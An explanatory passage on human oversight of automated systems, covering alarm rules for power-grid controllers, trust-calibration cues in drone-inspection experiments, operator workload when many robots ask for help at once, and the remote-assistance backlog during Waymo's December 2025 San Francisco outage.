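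A further test shows why it can be harder to warn about a capable controller than about a poor one. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple rule that sounded an alarm when one line was disconnected and another overloaded. They tried it on 24 month-long runs with two controllers, one that did nothing and one that searched for corrective actions. They then improved the rule by simulating the loss of more lines.

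| Alarm rule | Successful alarms, controller that did nothing | Successful alarms, controller that took action |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| With simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The passive controller failed in simple ways that the rule could detect. The active controller solved many of the simple problems, so the rule wasted its budget on overloads that the controller later cleared, and the remaining failures had more complicated causes. This suggests that improving a controller can make its failures rarer but also harder to predict.

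### Cues that appear when trust looks wrong

An attention budget does not reflect what the operator is doing when the alarm sounds. If she is already watching closely, the alarm adds little. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested a method that interrupts people only when they seem to be relying on automation at the wrong time.

Over-trust here means expecting the automation to do a task better than the operator would when it would actually do worse. Software can't observe that expectation, so the method treats choosing the automation as a sign of trust. It also needs an estimate of whether the operator or the automation would do better.

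Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to inspect it for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves, which took longer. The automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time at first. After six checkpoints a storm began, and the automatic inspection's accuracy fell to 50 per cent. An on-screen indicator showed everyone the automation's current reliability throughout.

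Four of the five groups also received a cue during the storm if they had just chosen the automatic inspection and had chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Group | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm |
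|---|---|---|
| Indicator only | 15% | 22% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% |

The group with only the indicator did not significantly change its behaviour, even though the display showed the drop in reliability and the storm was easy to see and hear. All four groups with cues inspected by hand significantly more often during the storm than before it. Only the group with the written message did so significantly more than the indicator-only group, perhaps because the message referred directly to the decision.

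During the storm, people who saw the message were right about 72 per cent of the time, and those with only the indicator about 60 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is about the size we would expect from the change in behaviour. Manual inspections were right about 88 per cent of the time in that period. Combining that figure with 50 per cent for the automation gives an expected accuracy of 74 per cent for the message group and 58 per cent for the indicator group. The message group did significantly better on a separate measure of how well people told roads with potholes from roads without them.

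The written message resembles the command displays that did the most harm to pilots when the displays were wrong. In this experiment the message was always right, because the researchers set the automation's accuracy and could assume that people would do better in the storm. A real system would have to estimate both the automation's accuracy and how well the person would do, and novices who overrate their own ability would complicate the comparison. The experiment also had no group that saw the message at fixed or random times, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the timing. The analysis included 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 flew off course and did not finish enough inspections.

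In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada report a second drone experiment, with 70 participants, in which a simple cue helped with both too little trust and too much. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* outlines a later method, Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which decides whether to show confidence information by predicting how it would change the person's reliance.

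Some pilots have asked for something similar. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) reports early findings from a virtual-reality cockpit in which software flew the aircraft during a dogfight. An indicator showed whether the software judged the aircraft to be attacking, neutral or on the defensive. Pilots found it useful, but some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The software revised its assessments several times a second, so a display had to slow the changes down to a speed that people could follow. This delay uses up some of the lead time.

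### When many controllers share a few operators

Operators who supervise several controllers at once depend on requests for help arriving at different times. Suppose 100 delivery robots each need one minute of help about every two hours, and three operators share the work. The robots create 50 minutes of work an hour, so each operator is busy about 28 per cent of the time. If the requests arrive at random, only about 1 in 20 comes when all three operators are busy.

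Thick fog then covers the whole area, and all 100 robots ask for help at once. At three requests a minute, the operators need about 33 minutes to answer everyone, and the average robot waits 16 minutes before anyone looks at its request. If each robot has five minutes before its problem becomes harmful, the operators can help 15 of them in time. With a response rate that low, asking would be the best choice in almost no situations in the earlier cost example.

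Hiring for the worst case is expensive. The company would need 20 operators to answer all 100 requests within five minutes, and on an ordinary day each would have two and a half minutes of work an hour. They would have the usual problem of staying alert while almost nothing happens.

A separate attention budget for each controller would not prevent the overload. If every robot had 3 units saved, the fleet could send 300 alarms in a few minutes and stay within its budgets. The limit would have to apply to the operators' combined attention, and the software would have to decide which requests deserved it. The software could also group requests with a common cause, so that an operator answered one question about the fog instead of 100, but a wrong answer would then affect all 100 robots. These are inferences from the arithmetic, since none of the operator experiments tested a shared budget.

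### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff advise the car rather than drive it, and that it normally continues by itself.

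According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

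A city hearing in March 2026 gave a clearer idea of the scale. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited company data showing 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each. Officials also said that more than 60 cars had to be moved manually. The city's emergency department made 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders, which was separate from the queue the cars were in, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

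Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or at least 35 for each assistant. That ratio may be enough when cars need help independently of one another. If all 800 cars in the area affected by the outage had requested help at once, and each request took one minute to resolve, 70 assistants would have needed more than 11 minutes, even if they had handled no requests from other cities.

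The evidence supports Waymo's account that requests came in faster than its staff could answer them, but it doesn't show that this caused every stoppage. CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with the company. A car that can't connect looks much like one waiting for staff to answer, but extra staff would help only the car that is waiting. Waymo has not published how many stoppages had each cause.

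The cars' fallback, stopping to wait for advice, made the delays worse. This is reasonable in a quiet side street, but at a busy junction it blocks everyone else. At 5.46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was stopping a fire engine from reaching a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 pm and told its cars to pull over or return to base. Stanford CIS points out that some of the cars were blocking one another, so one car could be stuck until another moved. A system that treated each car separately might have assigned an assistant to a car that couldn't move yet.

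Experts disagreed about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars safer. Waymo said at the hearing that it could now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark junctions would not need to ask for help. This removes the requests that caused the spike, but it also removes a human check during an unusual event, and it works only for kinds of events the company has planned for.

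Cars stalled again among the crowds at the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, despite advance planning. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* doesn't attribute the stalls to a shortage of remote staff, but they show that a fix for power cuts doesn't cover every event that affects many cars at once. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in November, after its cars had caused traffic backups during floods, Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service before more storms arrived. Pausing a fleet in advance avoids a surge of help requests without any car having to judge its own uncertainty, but it also means nobody can use the service, even on streets where the cars would have coped.

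### What grid operators see now

Control rooms for power networks work very differently from the competition, in which a controller acts and sends an alarm when it predicts that it will fail. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) write that grid engineers have limited access to automated decision support. When a line is congested, engineers check current and forecast data, draw on their experience and manually test possible solutions in a simulator.

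Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool to be used in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. The tool offers several possible actions, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation that the engineer can only accept or reject. The researchers say this draws on the engineer's expertise and reduces the risk of relying on the software too much or too little.

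Evidence against an option shows the engineer what might go wrong with it, much as notes about fog helped people reject bad plans for unmanned vehicles. It doesn't show her how likely the software is to be wrong, or alert her when she is busy with another task. GridOptions is also a decision aid rather than a controller, so it doesn't yet take any actions that she would have to override in time.

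Air traffic control already limits the demands on its operators in another way. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that the number of aircraft a region can handle depends mainly on how many its human controllers can monitor, so planners adjust flights and staffing in advance. A power company could similarly limit the share of its network that AI software runs at once, based on how many simultaneous requests its staff could answer. No study of grid operators has yet tested such a limit, so the right limit is unknown.
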